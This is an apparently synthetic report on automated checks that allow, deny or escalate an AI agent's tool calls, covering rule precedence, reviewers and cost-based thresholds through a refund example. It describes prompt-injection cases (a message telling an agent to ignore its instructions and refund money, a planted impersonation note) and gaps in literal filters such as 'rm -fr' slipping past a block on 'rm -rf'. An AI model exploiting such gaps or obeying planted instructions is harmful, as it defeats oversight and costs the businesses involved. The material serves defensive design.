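# The escalate verdict: automated checks that can allow, deny or refer an AI agent's action

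## What an escalate verdict is and why two verdicts are not enough

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions in other software, with little or no human direction between steps. It acts through tools, which are functions that run a shell command, send an email or pay money into an account. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* distinguishes agents from simple chatbots by whether the model itself controls the course of the work and picks the tools. In this report, an *action* is one tool call with its exact arguments, so refunds of 40 dollars and 4,000 dollars are different actions even if the agent uses the same tool for both.

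Many developers place an automated *check* between an agent and its tools. The check judges a proposed action before it runs and returns a *verdict*. It may consist of written rules, a model, or both. The simplest checks have two verdicts, allow and deny. A growing number have a third, *escalate*, which means that the system holds the action, refers the decision to a reviewer with more authority, and records what happened. The *reviewer* is usually a person, but can be a separate model. The third verdict is called REQUIRE_APPROVAL in *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026), a study of one such check under failure; "review" in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026); and ESCALATE in *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026), an open specification for checks on agents.

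### A refund that may be legitimate

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service agent that can look up orders, write to customers and issue refunds, and wants a check on the refunds. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a tutorial from Amazon's cloud-computing business, builds a nearly identical check. A single rule permits refunds under 1,000 dollars, and the system denies whatever no rule permits. In the tutorial's two test calls, the check allows a refund of 500 dollars and denies one of 2,000. AWS released Policy in AgentCore to all its customers in March 2026. The announcement, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), stresses that the rules sit outside the agent's code, so a security team can change them without changing the agent.

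Suppose a customer writes that a 4,000-dollar dining table arrived cracked, attaches photographs and asks for a refund. The agent finds the order, judges the complaint plausible and calls the refund tool for the full amount. The customer may well be telling the truth, but the photographs may show somebody else's table, or the message may contain text meant to hijack the model. OpenAI's guide gives an example of such text, which tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund 1,000 dollars to the sender.

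With the limit at 1,000 dollars, the check denies the refund. If the claim is honest, that is the wrong answer. The customer will probably telephone, an employee will pay the refund by hand through another system, and the check's log will show a refusal for money the company paid out. If the retailer raises the limit to 5,000 dollars, the honest customer gets the refund at once, but so does anyone with a convincing false claim below that amount. With only two verdicts, the retailer can adjust the limit to reduce wrongful refusals only by accepting more wrongful payments.

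Strict limits work against attackers. Uchibeke set up a live test with a $5,000 bounty, in which people tried to talk an agent into forbidden actions. They succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one. Two verdicts would be enough if stopping attackers were the only aim, but a retailer also has to care about how many honest customers the same limits would turn away, which the attackers' success rate doesn't show.

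A less crude rule would look at more than the amount. It could, for example, allow the refund if the carrier had already collected the table. Designers should write better rules first because they shrink the problem, but two kinds of case remain. In the first, the deciding fact, such as whether the crack in the photograph is old, is not in any database that the check can read. In the second, the facts are plain, but the company still wants a particular person to answer for the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reserves its third verdict for this second kind, an action that is lawful but consequential. OpenAI's guide likewise lists authorizing large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight, at least until the developers are confident that the agent is reliable.

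With an escalate verdict, the retailer can keep 1,000 dollars as the limit for automatic payment and still refund the table. The 4,000-dollar refund waits until a support manager has looked at the order, the photographs and the agent's stated reason, and approves or refuses it. This takes the manager's time and makes the customer wait, even when the claim is honest.

### The four parts of an escalation

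An escalate verdict, in the sense used from here on, has four parts:

1. The system holds the action, which does not run while the decision is open.
2. The decision passes to a named authority, meaning a person, a role or a separate model that is entitled to make it.
3. The system has a stated default for the case in which nobody answers in time.
4. The system writes an *audit record*, the stored account of what the agent proposed, which rule applied, who decided, why, and what then happened.

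All four appear in Microsoft's *Approval Workflows*, a tutorial chapter that adds the third verdict to a check that could previously only allow or deny. The chapter compares this to a bank teller, who takes a deposit alone but calls a manager before wiring 50,000 dollars overseas. In the sample code, a finance agent tries to transfer 5,000 dollars to a vendor. The software creates a request with its own identifier, marks it as pending and suspends the agent. A manager approves the request, and the software stores the manager's address with the approval. If no one had answered within 300 seconds, the software would have denied the request.

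Take any one part away and something weaker is left, though it often keeps the name.

Without the hold, an escalation is only a warning or a log entry. Software for checking agents commonly offers this as a setting. In the system that Shaw studied, an operator can put an agent's role into "observe" mode, which runs calls that the rules would deny and records the denials. AWS has a similar mode called LOG_ONLY and recommends it for testing. Both are useful for trying out rules before enforcing them. In the refund case, though, the manager would read about the $4,000 only after it had been sent.

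Unless a named authority is responsible for deciding, an escalated action only waits. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) distinguishes escalating from pausing and deferring, which also stop an agent temporarily. To *pause* is to suspend the agent until some condition resolves, and to *defer* is to let it proceed only once a later condition holds, such as the completion of a device security scan. Neither needs anyone's judgement. Escalating, in Tallam's definition, routes the decision to an adjudicator with higher authority, which may be a human, a more authorized agent or an external workflow. A refund request sent to a shared inbox that no one is assigned to read has no adjudicator, so if the default is to refuse, the customer is denied after a delay.

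Software always has a default for when nobody answers an escalated request, whether or not anyone chose it. An agent left waiting forever has in effect been denied, with no reason given and nobody to appeal to. A timer elsewhere in the system may also expire and let the action through, which is worse. Microsoft's tutorial argues that an unanswered request "should not silently become an approval". It lets developers choose the opposite default, but notes that an action that can safely go ahead unreviewed hardly needed escalating. This is debatable in some cases, since delaying an action can cause harm, but the default should be written down whichever one is right.

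The record is the easiest part to leave out, because a manager can approve a refund over the telephone and the customer will be paid without it. Shaw gives the example of a 450-dollar refund that a check allows moments before its database crashes and loses the last few seconds of entries. An auditor who later asks on whose authority the company paid will find no entry and no sign that one is missing. The example is invented, but Shaw reproduced the fault. With a database setting that confirms entries before they are safely on disk, crashes erased seven decisions that the check had already sent out, and the remaining log still passed its integrity test.

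A third value in the code is therefore weak evidence that a system can escalate. The rule language in Microsoft's tutorial has only allow and deny, so the sample rules for transfers and emails are denials whose message contains "requires human approval", and separate code looks for that phrase. The tutorial warns that if someone rewords the message, the check will silently start to deny what it used to escalate. Uchibeke's specification has a proper third value, but the accompanying software did not yet implement it at publication. The published algorithm tests the refund rules first and returns a denial as soon as a refund breaks one, for instance by exceeding the agent's limit. It escalates a refund only if the refund passes every rule and a single flag in the agent's credentials is switched on. With a limit of 1,000 dollars, the check denies the refund for the table. With a limit of 5,000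 dollars and the flag switched on, it escalates that refund along with every five-dollar refund.

A check can also have more than three verdicts. Tallam objects to yes-or-no checks in general and proposes six kinds of interruption, including *narrow*, which lets the agent proceed with fewer permissions, and *modify*, which rewrites the action before it runs. A reviewer may well want to change an action, for example by setting the refund for a still-usable table at 2,500 dollars. With three verdicts, the reviewer can deny the first action and the agent can propose a second one with the new amount. This is clumsier, but it ties each approval to exactly one set of arguments.

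### Two other things called escalation

People who work with agents use the word "escalation" for at least two other events, and the differences matter for safety.

The agent itself may ask for help, which is the most common meaning of "escalate" in customer service. OpenAI's guide recommends that an agent escalate to a human after failing several times to understand a customer. Such a request depends on the agent recognizing that it needs help. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests agents' judgement of when to ask before acting. In some of its experiments, the tools log the model's actions without blocking any, including unauthorized ones. That is a sensible way to study an agent's restraint, but restraint can't replace a check, because an agent fooled by the message about the table has no reason to ask. A check on the amount returns the same verdict whether or not the agent was fooled, but the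 agent may notice a contradiction in the customer's story that no rule covers, so there is good reason to want both.

The agent may also request more permissions, such as a refund limit of $5,000 instead of $1,000. Granting that request affects every later refund, whereas approving an escalated action allows only one refund. Security engineers use the related term *privilege escalation* to mean gaining rights that nobody granted. Uchibeke lists it among the threats the specification defends against, so the same document uses "escalation" for both an attack and a safeguard. From here on, escalation means only that a check refers an action to a reviewer.

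### Older relatives

The idea that an automatic decision-maker should sometimes decline to decide is much older than AI agents. In pattern recognition, it is called the *reject option*. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimum rule for when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it, and related the error rate to the rejection rate. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues survey later work in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) and sort rejections by cause. An *ambiguity* rejection covers inputs in a region where the model cannot recover the right answer, as when honest and dishonest complaints read alike. A *novelty* rejection covers inputs unlike anything in the training data. They mention that a human expert can take over the rejected cases. *Learning with Rejection* describes a case similar to the refund agent, in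 which a spoken-dialogue system transfers a call to a customer representative, which is often better than making a wrong prediction.

The reject option covers only one of the two reasons for escalating, which is doubt about the right answer. If a classifier's output left no doubt that the table was broken, the classifier would not reject the case, but the retailer might still want a manager to sign for 4,000 dollars. Rejection is also only an output, so somebody else has to arrange for the action to wait and for a person to receive it.

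Access control, the branch of computer security that governs who may do what to which resource, also has results beyond yes and no. The standards body OASIS publishes XACML, a language for writing access rules. XACML separates the *decision point*, which evaluates the rules, from the *enforcement point*, which guards the resource and carries out the result. In version 3.0, the decision point can return one of four results, Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate. NotApplicable means that it has no rule for the request. Indeterminate means that it could not evaluate the request, and the standard lists missing attributes, network errors while fetching rules, division by zero and syntax errors as example causes.

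Indeterminate means that the evaluation failed, so it isn't an early form of the escalate verdict, even though neither result is a yes or a no. An escalate verdict comes from an evaluation that worked: the check read the amount and found the rule for large refunds, which assigns the decision to a manager. XACML doesn't define how a basic enforcement point should respond to Indeterminate. A "deny-biased" one refuses everything except a Permit, and a "permit-biased" one allows everything except a Deny. If the order database is down when the agent requests the refund for the table, a deny-biased enforcement point refuses the refund and a permit-biased one pays out 4,000 dollars, and neither is required to hold the request for someone to review.

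A designer can build a referral on top of XACML. A Permit can come with *obligations*, duties the enforcement point must be able and willing to fulfill before it grants access, and one of these could be to obtain a manager's signature. A rule can also require several people to approve a high-value transaction. But XACML has no decision value that sends a request to a person. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that develops XACML further, keeps the same four values.

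Newer checks for agents tend to distinguish between a check that breaks down and one that refers an action. In the system Shaw tested, a check that cannot finish returns an error instead of a verdict, and a separate setting determines whether the agent's call runs. REQUIRE_APPROVAL is a verdict like the other two, and the check must record it before sending it. The distinction helps the people running the system because they need an engineer to fix a broken database but a manager to review a $4,000 refund.

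## Writing the rules that say which actions are escalated

A check can send the 4,000-dollar refund to a manager only if somebody has written a rule that covers the refund and names the manager. Companies have long written such rules for their employees. A clerk who finds that two rules conflict, or that none fits, will usually ask someone, but software applies the rules literally, so whoever writes them has to settle conflicts and gaps in advance.

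### The parts of a rule

A rule needs an action to match, conditions, a verdict and, if the verdict is escalate, the role of the reviewer. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a file format in which every rule has fields for who is acting, the action, the thing acted on, the condition and the effect. The effect must be allow, deny or require_escalation, and a rule can also list the evidence it requires. One example card governs a bank's payments agent. Slightly shortened, three of its rules are:

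- *Allow* a payment if the customer has passed the identity check, the risk score is below 0.70, the bank has reasonable trust in the device, there is no sanctions hit, the amount is at most 2,000, and the customer has paid this recipient before.
- *Escalate* it if the risk score is 0.70 or higher, if 1,000 or more would go to a new recipient, if trust in the device is low, if the location does not match, or if the recipient partly matches a sanctions list.
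- *Deny* it if the customer has not passed the identity check, if there is a sanctions hit, if the account carries a "mule account" flag (a sign of money laundering), or if a tamper check has failed.

The abridged schema that Mavračić prints has no field for the reviewer, and a rule that doesn't specify who reviews the action has the same weakness as the shared inbox. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, let a rule specify a review queue and the types of evidence it requires. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, attach human approval to the verdict as an obligation, which a designer could also do with XACML.

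### A policy for the refund agent

The invented policy below has eight rules. The first six apply to the refund tool.

| Rule | Condition | Verdict | Reviewer or next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpayment | Refunds on the order would add up to more than the customer paid | Deny | None |
| Double payment | The customer's bank has already returned the money | Deny | None |
| No photographs | The customer reports damage but has sent no photographs | Deny | Agent asks for photographs and tries again |
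| Large refund | The amount is over $1,000 | Escalate | Support manager |
| Bank transfer | The money would go to a bank account instead of the card that paid | Escalate | Fraud team |
| Routine refund | The amount is $1,000 or less, and the order belongs to the signed-in customer and arrived in the past 60 days | Allow | None |
| Order lookup | The agent looks up an order of the signed-in customer | Allow | None |
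| Customer message | The agent writes to the email address on the order | Allow | None |

The large-refund rule depends on the amount. The bank-transfer rule depends on the destination and on whether the transfer can be reversed, because money sent to a stranger's account is hard to get back. The routine-refund rule limits what the agent may do on its own, and the no-photographs rule covers missing evidence. A refund that matches no rule goes to the support manager. The check denies every other unmatched action, such as looking up a different customer's order.

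Suppose the agent proposes five refunds for damaged goods. All the customers have sent photographs, and every item except a rug arrived within the past 60 days.

| Proposed refund | Matching rules | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| $40 for a lamp, to the card | Routine refund | Allow |
| $4,000 for the dining table, to the card | Large refund | Escalate to the support manager |
| $600 for a chair, by bank transfer | Routine refund, bank transfer | Escalate to the fraud team |
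| $4,000 for a table, after the bank has returned the money | Double payment, large refund | Deny |
| $200 for a rug that arrived four months ago, to the card | None | Escalate to the support manager |

### When several rules match

The check finds every rule that matches the action and returns the strictest verdict among them. Deny overrides escalate, and escalate overrides allow. The routine-refund rule alone would have allowed the refund for the chair, but the bank-transfer rule also matches and is stricter, so the check holds the payment.

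The reason for this order is that people add rules at different times and for different purposes. If the strictest verdict always applies, a new permission can't cancel a prohibition that somebody else was relying on, and a rule's position in the file doesn't matter. Mavračić's payment rules show what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose a customer sends 500 to an account they have paid before, which now carries the mule-account flag. If everything else is in order, both the allow rule and the deny rule match, because the allow rule doesn't test for the flag. A check that stops at the first match, in the printed order, would allow the payment, while one that applies the strictest verdict would deny it. Mavračić mentions that cards can define precedence but gives none for these rules.

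VeriWeave Govern, a rule-based check by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, gives deny rules precedence, so it denies an action if any matching rule denies it. Otherwise, it escalates the action if a matching rule escalates it, if required evidence is missing or if no rule matches. It allows all other actions. The researchers tested it on 60,000 generated cases, each labelled with a correct verdict, and it wrongly allowed none. Without deny precedence, it wrongly allowed 21% of all cases, and its accuracy fell from 99% to 77%.

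The test shows that the system's other safeguards, which were still running, didn't catch these errors. But the 21% figure doesn't predict the result for a real policy, because the researchers decided how many conflicts to generate and labelled the cases with the same logic the check uses.

The drawback of strict precedence is that adding a permission can't correct an overly broad denial. Someone has to edit the denial itself. This applies even in software that lets developers rank their rules. In the library that ai-tool-guard's *Policy Engine* documents, a rule's priority number affects only the order of evaluation, so a high-priority allow doesn't override a low-priority deny. The library also records every rule that matched, so an auditor can see any permission that was overridden. *Agentao* (2026) describes software for running agents that has a similar aim. It takes its rules from several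 layers so that broad permissions don't override restrictions on a particular task.

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) does the opposite and uses an ordered list in which the first matching rule decides the verdict. This is reasonable here because the system describes each call by five attributes with two to four possible values each. That gives only 96 combinations, so a careful person could check the verdict for every one. A policy that depends on amounts, dates and account numbers has far too many combinations to check this way.

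When two escalation rules match the same action, precedence among verdicts doesn't determine who reviews it. A 3,000-dollar refund by bank transfer matches both the large-refund rule and the bank-transfer rule, which name different reviewers. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), only the highest-priority approval policy applies in such cases. Requiring both approvals would be safer for the retailer, because the manager judges whether the complaint is fair and the fraud team judges whether the account belongs to the customer.

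### When no rule matches

It is easy to leave gaps in the rules. The retailer's staff may never have discussed complaints that arrive after four months, so no rule covers the rug. The payment rules above don't cover a low-risk payment of 3,000 to a familiar recipient, or one of 500 to a new recipient. Mavračić prints only some of the card's rules, so the full card may cover these payments, but the validation checks listed in the paper cover format, dates, required entries and permitted effects, not gaps or overlaps between rules.

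Designers disagree about what a check should do with an action that no rule matches. AWS's check and MetaPermit deny it, and VeriWeave Govern escalates it. The ai-tool-guard library allows it, although its documentation includes a warning to add a rule that covers all remaining actions. In VeriWeave Govern's tests, switching off the safeguard for unknown actions led the check to wrongly allow 13% of cases.

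Allowing by default is hard to defend for an agent that can spend money. Whether to deny or escalate instead depends on the tool. A refund that matches no rule is probably a case the rule writers overlooked, and an honest customer may be waiting, so it makes sense to ask a person. If the same kind of refund keeps reaching the manager, the retailer should write a rule for it, as Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also recommend. If the agent tries to delete a customer's account, it is using a tool it should not be using, and denying the action does no harm.

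### Choosing between deny and escalate

A useful test for whether to escalate an action or deny it is to try to name the person who could approve it. Nobody at the retailer may refund more than a customer paid. A manager who received such a request could only refuse it or approve it by mistake, so the check should deny it. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls rules of this kind hard invariants and gives the example of a ban on outbound network actions that stem from instructions planted in outside content, whatever the user's task.

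When an action lacks evidence that the agent can collect, the check should deny it and say what is missing. If the customer with the cracked table had sent no photographs, a manager could do little except ask for them, which the agent can do itself. The no-photographs rule and the large-refund rule would both match, so the check would deny the refund and give the agent the reason. Once the photographs arrived, the agent would propose the refund again, only the large-refund rule would match, and the manager would receive a complete file. Ma and colleagues' check also returns the reason for a denial, or the next step required, so that the agent can continue. The same reasoning supports Mavračić's rule that denies payments by customers who have not passed the identity check, since a supervisor's approval wouldn't establish who they are.

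VeriWeave Govern escalates when evidence is missing, which is sensible if only a person can find or assess it. It requires particular types of evidence, so ten weak documents can't replace one approved change record. Some actions still need a reviewer when the evidence is complete. For example, VeriWeave Govern escalates a software release even if it has an approved change ticket, test results and a plan for undoing it, because those documents don't show that an accountable person has accepted the release.

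Escalation is the right verdict when the doubt concerns authority or judgement. Zhang and colleagues use a separate class of rules, *procedural obligations*, for matters beyond the agent's authority. These rules apply, for example, when the link between the user's request and the target is weak, or when it is unclear whether a detail such as an account number came from the user or from an untrusted page. Their check returns only allow or deny, and it denies the action until the agent has met the obligation.

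A banking test in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) shows how a check that can only allow or block calls can stop a legitimate payment. A user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The check permits payments only to recipients whom the user has named or paid before. This rule blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but it also blocked the genuine one, because the right account number appears only in the bill. An escalate verdict would have let the user look at the account number and decide.

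Calling a rule "hard" leaves open whether it blocks an action or escalates it. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) divides rules into hard and soft. Breaking a hard rule always leads to a block or an escalation. Breaking a soft rule produces a warning, which the system may combine with a model's assessment of the situation before it allows or escalates the action. High-value payments come under a hard rule and trading in volatile stocks under a soft one. For attempts to read stored credentials, the framework's table of examples gives a hard rule that blocks them, but its sample code gives a hard rule that requires human approval for the same kind of access. A company that adopted the framework would have to decide whether anyone may approve such a request. Cheng and colleagues have not yet tried the framework in production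 or compared it with alternatives.

### Hooks in Claude Code

Most of these formats are design proposals that researchers have tried on examples, generated cases or simulated tasks, but the hooks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are part of a released product. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* defines them as commands or other handlers that run automatically at set points. A "PreToolUse" hook runs after the model has written a tool call and before the call executes. It receives the tool's name and arguments and can return allow, deny or ask, along with a reason. The reason goes to Claude with a deny and to the user with an ask. A fourth value, defer, pauses an unattended run so that another program can collect an answer.

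If several hooks disagree, deny takes precedence over defer, defer over ask, and ask over allow. If a hook returns nothing, the call continues through Claude Code's normal permission process. The deny and ask rules in that process still apply when a hook returns allow, so a carelessly written hook can't override an existing prohibition.

An ask resembles an escalation, but the question goes to the user of the session, who may have no more authority than the agent. This is fine for a programmer who wants to confirm changes to their own files. In the retailer's case, the user might be a junior employee, and the developers would have to build their own way of sending the question to the manager.

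Hooks also apply written rules literally. Anthropic's example script blocks shell commands that contain the text "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it, but does not block "rm -fr", which does the same thing. Anthropic warns of a similar problem on Windows, where file paths reach the hook with backslashes. A hook that checks for "/src/" never finds a match, and the call proceeds.

### Rules compared with a policy in prose

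The alternative is to give a model the policy in prose and let it judge each action. Prose can include conditions that no database field records, such as whether the customer really agreed to a change. A model can also recognize that "rm -fr" does the same thing as "rm -rf".

Leaving the agent to apply the policy itself worked badly in Yu and colleagues' test with simulated airline customers. The agent had the airline's policy in its instructions, yet 234 of its 353 calls that changed something (66%) broke the clauses the researchers measured. Part of the problem was ambiguity, since the figure was 37% under a looser reading of the clause on customer confirmation. When the researchers turned the policy into rules and checked every call against them, 3 of 116 calls (2.6%) broke the same clauses.

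Converting prose into rules introduces errors. Yu and colleagues had a model draft the rules, and it turned an instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools the agent needed to log the user in. The model also attached a confirmation requirement to eight tools that only read information. Automatic tests repaired or rejected 37% of the drafted airline rules and 13% of the retail ones for structural defects like these.

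Another rule, in a trial domain, was well formed but blocked 96% of the relevant calls in runs where the agent had done its task correctly. The researchers found the problem by replaying the rules over recorded conversations. The retailer could likewise test the table above on last year's refunds before enforcing it.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues compared written rules with a language model. Two people judged 150 invented scenarios based on EU and Austrian law and agreed on every one, which suggests that the cases were fairly clear. Three rule-based checks, including VeriWeave Govern, each escalated 30 of the 80 actions that both people would have allowed, and made no other mistakes. The model, Gemma 4 31B, read the facts and summaries of the law. It made four mistakes, escalating one action that it should have allowed and three that it should have denied. Neither the rules nor the model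 wrongly allowed an action.

This is weaker evidence against written rules than it looks, because all three rule-based checks ran equivalent policies, which the researchers had written more cautiously than the two people judged necessary. Better-written rules might have matched the model. The model made fewer mistakes, but three of them would have sent a forbidden action to someone who might approve it.

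Models that read prose may also invent conditions. *PolicyGuide* (2026) instructs its judging model to apply exactly the prerequisites that the policy states, "adding none it does not state". Models can also reach different verdicts on nearly identical cases, and an attacker can mislead them. In an example from Ma and colleagues, Alice asks her agent to refund 1,500 dollars to Bob, but an attacker named Eve has planted a note in Alice's transaction history that impersonates Alice and directs the money to Eve. The note may fool the agent, and it may also fool a second model that has to approve the payment.

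Several designs therefore have a model answer narrow questions and use written rules to reach the verdict. In MetaPermit, a model fills in the five attributes, such as whether the call's arguments fit the user's request, and fixed rules turn the values into a verdict. Two of the attributes depend only on the user's request, so Eve's note can't affect them. Ma and colleagues found these decisions 31% more consistent than those of a model that judged the calls directly.

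*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a check that divides the work by type of evidence. Code tests dates, amounts and records, while a model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation. The wording of those questions matters. One telephone-support policy included a step for enabling roaming. When written as a condition, that step looked settled if the user was not travelling, even though nobody had asked whether they were. The researchers had to add an instruction that a condition nobody has discussed is not ruled out. The check has no escalate verdict. After it has sent a tool call back twice, the agent's next attempt runs unchecked, just when a reviewer would be most useful.

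For the refund agent, a similar division would leave amounts, dates and accounts to the eight written rules. The no-photographs rule can check only whether the customer has sent pictures. A model could judge whether they show the item on the order, and a ninth rule could escalate the refund to the fraud team unless the answer was a confident yes.

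## Setting the thresholds between allow, escalate and deny

If a rule sends a refund to the fraud team unless a model is confident about the photographs, developers need to choose a number for "confident". They usually set such thresholds by intuition, but they can also calculate them from the cost of each kind of mistake, the cost of a review and the skill of the reviewer.

Let *p* be the probability that a proposed action is harmful, given the information available to the check. Let *H* be the cost of allowing a harmful action, *B* the cost of denying a harmless one, and *L* the cost of a review. For a 1,000-dollar refund, *H* is 1,000 dollars, the amount the retailer loses if the claim is false. Suppose *B* is 20 dollars, which covers the customer's phone call and an employee's time to issue the refund by hand, and *L* is 2 dollars, or about four minutes of a manager's time at 30 dollars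 an hour. *L* also includes the honest customer's wait, which would raise it slightly.

### With a reviewer who is always right

Each verdict has an expected cost:

- Allowing the action costs *pH*.
- Denying it costs (1 − *p*)*B*, because the denial is needless only if the action was harmless.
- Escalating it costs *L* whatever *p* is, because a perfect reviewer refuses every harmful action and approves every harmless one.

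Allowing is cheaper than escalating if *pH* < *L*, that is, if *p* < *L*/*H*. Denying is cheaper than escalating if (1 − *p*)*B* < *L*, that is, if *p* > 1 − *L*/*B*. Between the two thresholds, the check should escalate. With the numbers above, the thresholds are 0.002 and 0.9, so the check allows the refund if fewer than one in 500 such claims is false, denies it if more than nine in ten are, and escalates everything else to the manager.

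With only two verdicts, the retailer would compare *pH* with (1 − *p*)*B* and deny every refund for which *p* exceeds *B*/(*B* + *H*), or about 0.0196. Just above that threshold, 98% of the customers it turned away would be honest. At the threshold, allowing and denying each cost 19.60 dollars on average and a review costs 2 dollars, so a good reviewer saves the most there.

The refund limit in the retailer's policy is a threshold on *H*, with *p* held fixed. If 0.2% of claims are false whatever the price of the goods, *pH* is less than *L* for every refund below 1,000 dollars. For the 4,000-dollar table, the check should pay automatically only if *p* is below 0.0005. If the retailer found that long-standing customers made false claims half as often as others, it could double their limit.

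The band exists only if the lower threshold is below the upper one. This requires *L*/*H* + *L*/*B* to be less than 1, so in this example a review has to cost less than about 19.60 dollars. If a review costs more than a needless denial, denying is cheaper than escalating at every value of *p*. It is common for reviews to cost more than needless denials with coding agents. An agent that is denied permission to delete a folder can often rename it and carry on, so the denial costs almost nothing and there is little reason to interrupt a person.

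### With a reviewer who misses harmful actions

Now suppose that the reviewer catches only a share *r* of harmful actions, though still never refuses a harmless one. Escalating then costs *L* + *p*(1 − *r*)*H*, because some of the harm gets past the reviewer. Allowing is cheaper than escalating if

*pH* < *L* + *p*(1 − *r*)*H*, or *p* < *L*/(*rH*).

Denying is cheaper than escalating if

(1 − *p*)*B* < *L* + *p*(1 − *r*)*H*, or *p* > (*B* − *L*)/(*B* + (1 − *r*)*H*).

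Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automatic classifier caught 89% of the same commands. These rates are two realistic values of *r*.

| Share of harmful actions caught (*r*) | Allow below | Deny above | Cost of escalating when *p* is 0.0196 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.002 | 0.90 | $2.00 |
| 89% | 0.0022 | 0.14 | $4.16 |
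| 13.6% | 0.015 | 0.020 | $18.94 |

There is little reason to escalate to a weak reviewer. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful actions, escalation is the cheapest verdict only when *p* is between about 1.5% and 2%, and even then it saves at most 67 cents on a decision that would otherwise cost 19.60 dollars. Setting the two thresholds equal shows that the reviewer must catch more than *L*/*H* + *L*/*B* of harmful actions, which is 10.2% here, for escalation to be the cheapest verdict at any value of *p*.

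Most of the actions that leave the band become denials. For example, a refund with a 3% chance of being false costs $30 on average to allow, $27.92 to escalate to the weak reviewer, and $19.40 to deny. The retailer should deny it, even though this turns away 97 honest customers in every 100, because the reviewer can't reliably tell them apart from the other three.

The upper threshold is more sensitive to reviewer error. It falls from 0.9 to 0.14 when the reviewer misses only 11% of harmful actions, because 11% of 1,000 dollars is 110 dollars, far more than the 20 dollars a needless denial costs. Unless the reviewer is nearly perfect, the check should deny the most suspicious actions and escalate only moderately doubtful ones.

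The 13.6% figure comes from people approving commands during a coding study. It is weak evidence of how well a manager would judge a refund from an order and photographs, so the retailer would have to measure its own *r*. That value will differ between kinds of refund and will fall as reviewers tire. Reviewers also refuse some harmless actions, and wrongly refusing one honest claim in twenty adds about a dollar to the cost of each review.

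The thresholds don't apply to refunds that the company escalates to make a particular person accountable for them. A low *r* still matters for these refunds, because a manager who signs without paying attention can be blamed for a loss but doesn't prevent it.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The calculation with a perfect reviewer is a version of Chow's rule, from the 1970 paper on the reject option. Under this rule, a recognition system rejects an input if the probability of the most likely class is below a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*, the system should choose the first class when its probability is above 1 − *c*, choose the second when that probability is below *c*, and reject the input when it is in between. The formulas above give the same result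 when *H* and *B* are 1 and *L* is *c*. Chow's band is symmetrical because both errors cost the same, whereas the refund agent's band starts very close to zero.

The 2020 paper also points out that the system doesn't need exact probabilities. If *c* is 0.2, a probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as one of 0.96. A check likewise only has to sort actions into three groups. This is still difficult at the lower threshold, because the check has to distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 300.

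*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that the probabilities can't be known exactly in practice. Its method uses the classifier's measured trade-off between misses and false alarms and limits the share of cases it may reject, so nobody has to quantify how bad an error is. Similarly, a retailer that can't agree on *H* but knows its manager can review 40 refunds a day could rank the refunds by risk and escalate about 40.

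Chow's rule gives every rejection a fixed penalty and ignores what happens to the rejected case. A later line of research, *learning to defer*, takes the next decision-maker into account. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) describes this approach as sending rejected cases to an outside expert and learning the system's predictions and its deferral rule together. In the terms used here, *r* then depends on the case. A support manager may spot nearly every false claim about furniture but hardly any stolen bank accounts, and so be the right reviewer for the table case but not for a bank transfer.

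*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) notes that most of this research assumes the expert's skill stays constant, and names two exceptions. FALCON models experts who tire, and DeCCaF assigns each expert a fixed error rate but limits how many cases each expert handles.

### Finding the numbers

*L* is the easiest of the four quantities to measure. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculates it by multiplying the time people spend on reviews by their hourly pay. To estimate the risk, the study trains a second model to predict whether the moderating model has made a mistake. It escalates a case if the predicted chance of a correct answer falls below a threshold based on the costs.

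For refunds, the retailer can estimate *p* from its records, but estimating a small probability takes a lot of data. If it has never found a false claim among refunds of a certain kind, it needs about 1,500 such refunds to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% are false. An agent may have used a new tool only 30 times, which is too few to justify automatic approval at this threshold even if nothing has gone wrong. New tools whose failures would be serious should therefore start in the escalate band.

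Some harms have no agreed definition, so more data won't settle *p* for them. Turan had a language model label 125 actions by coding agents while playing three kinds of reviewer. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one 45. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These were simulated reviewers, and real ones might agree more or less. But two sensible engineers could well disagree about whether an agent should install an unfamiliar package. A false refund claim is clearer because the company may eventually find out the truth, and Turan excludes such cases from the argument.

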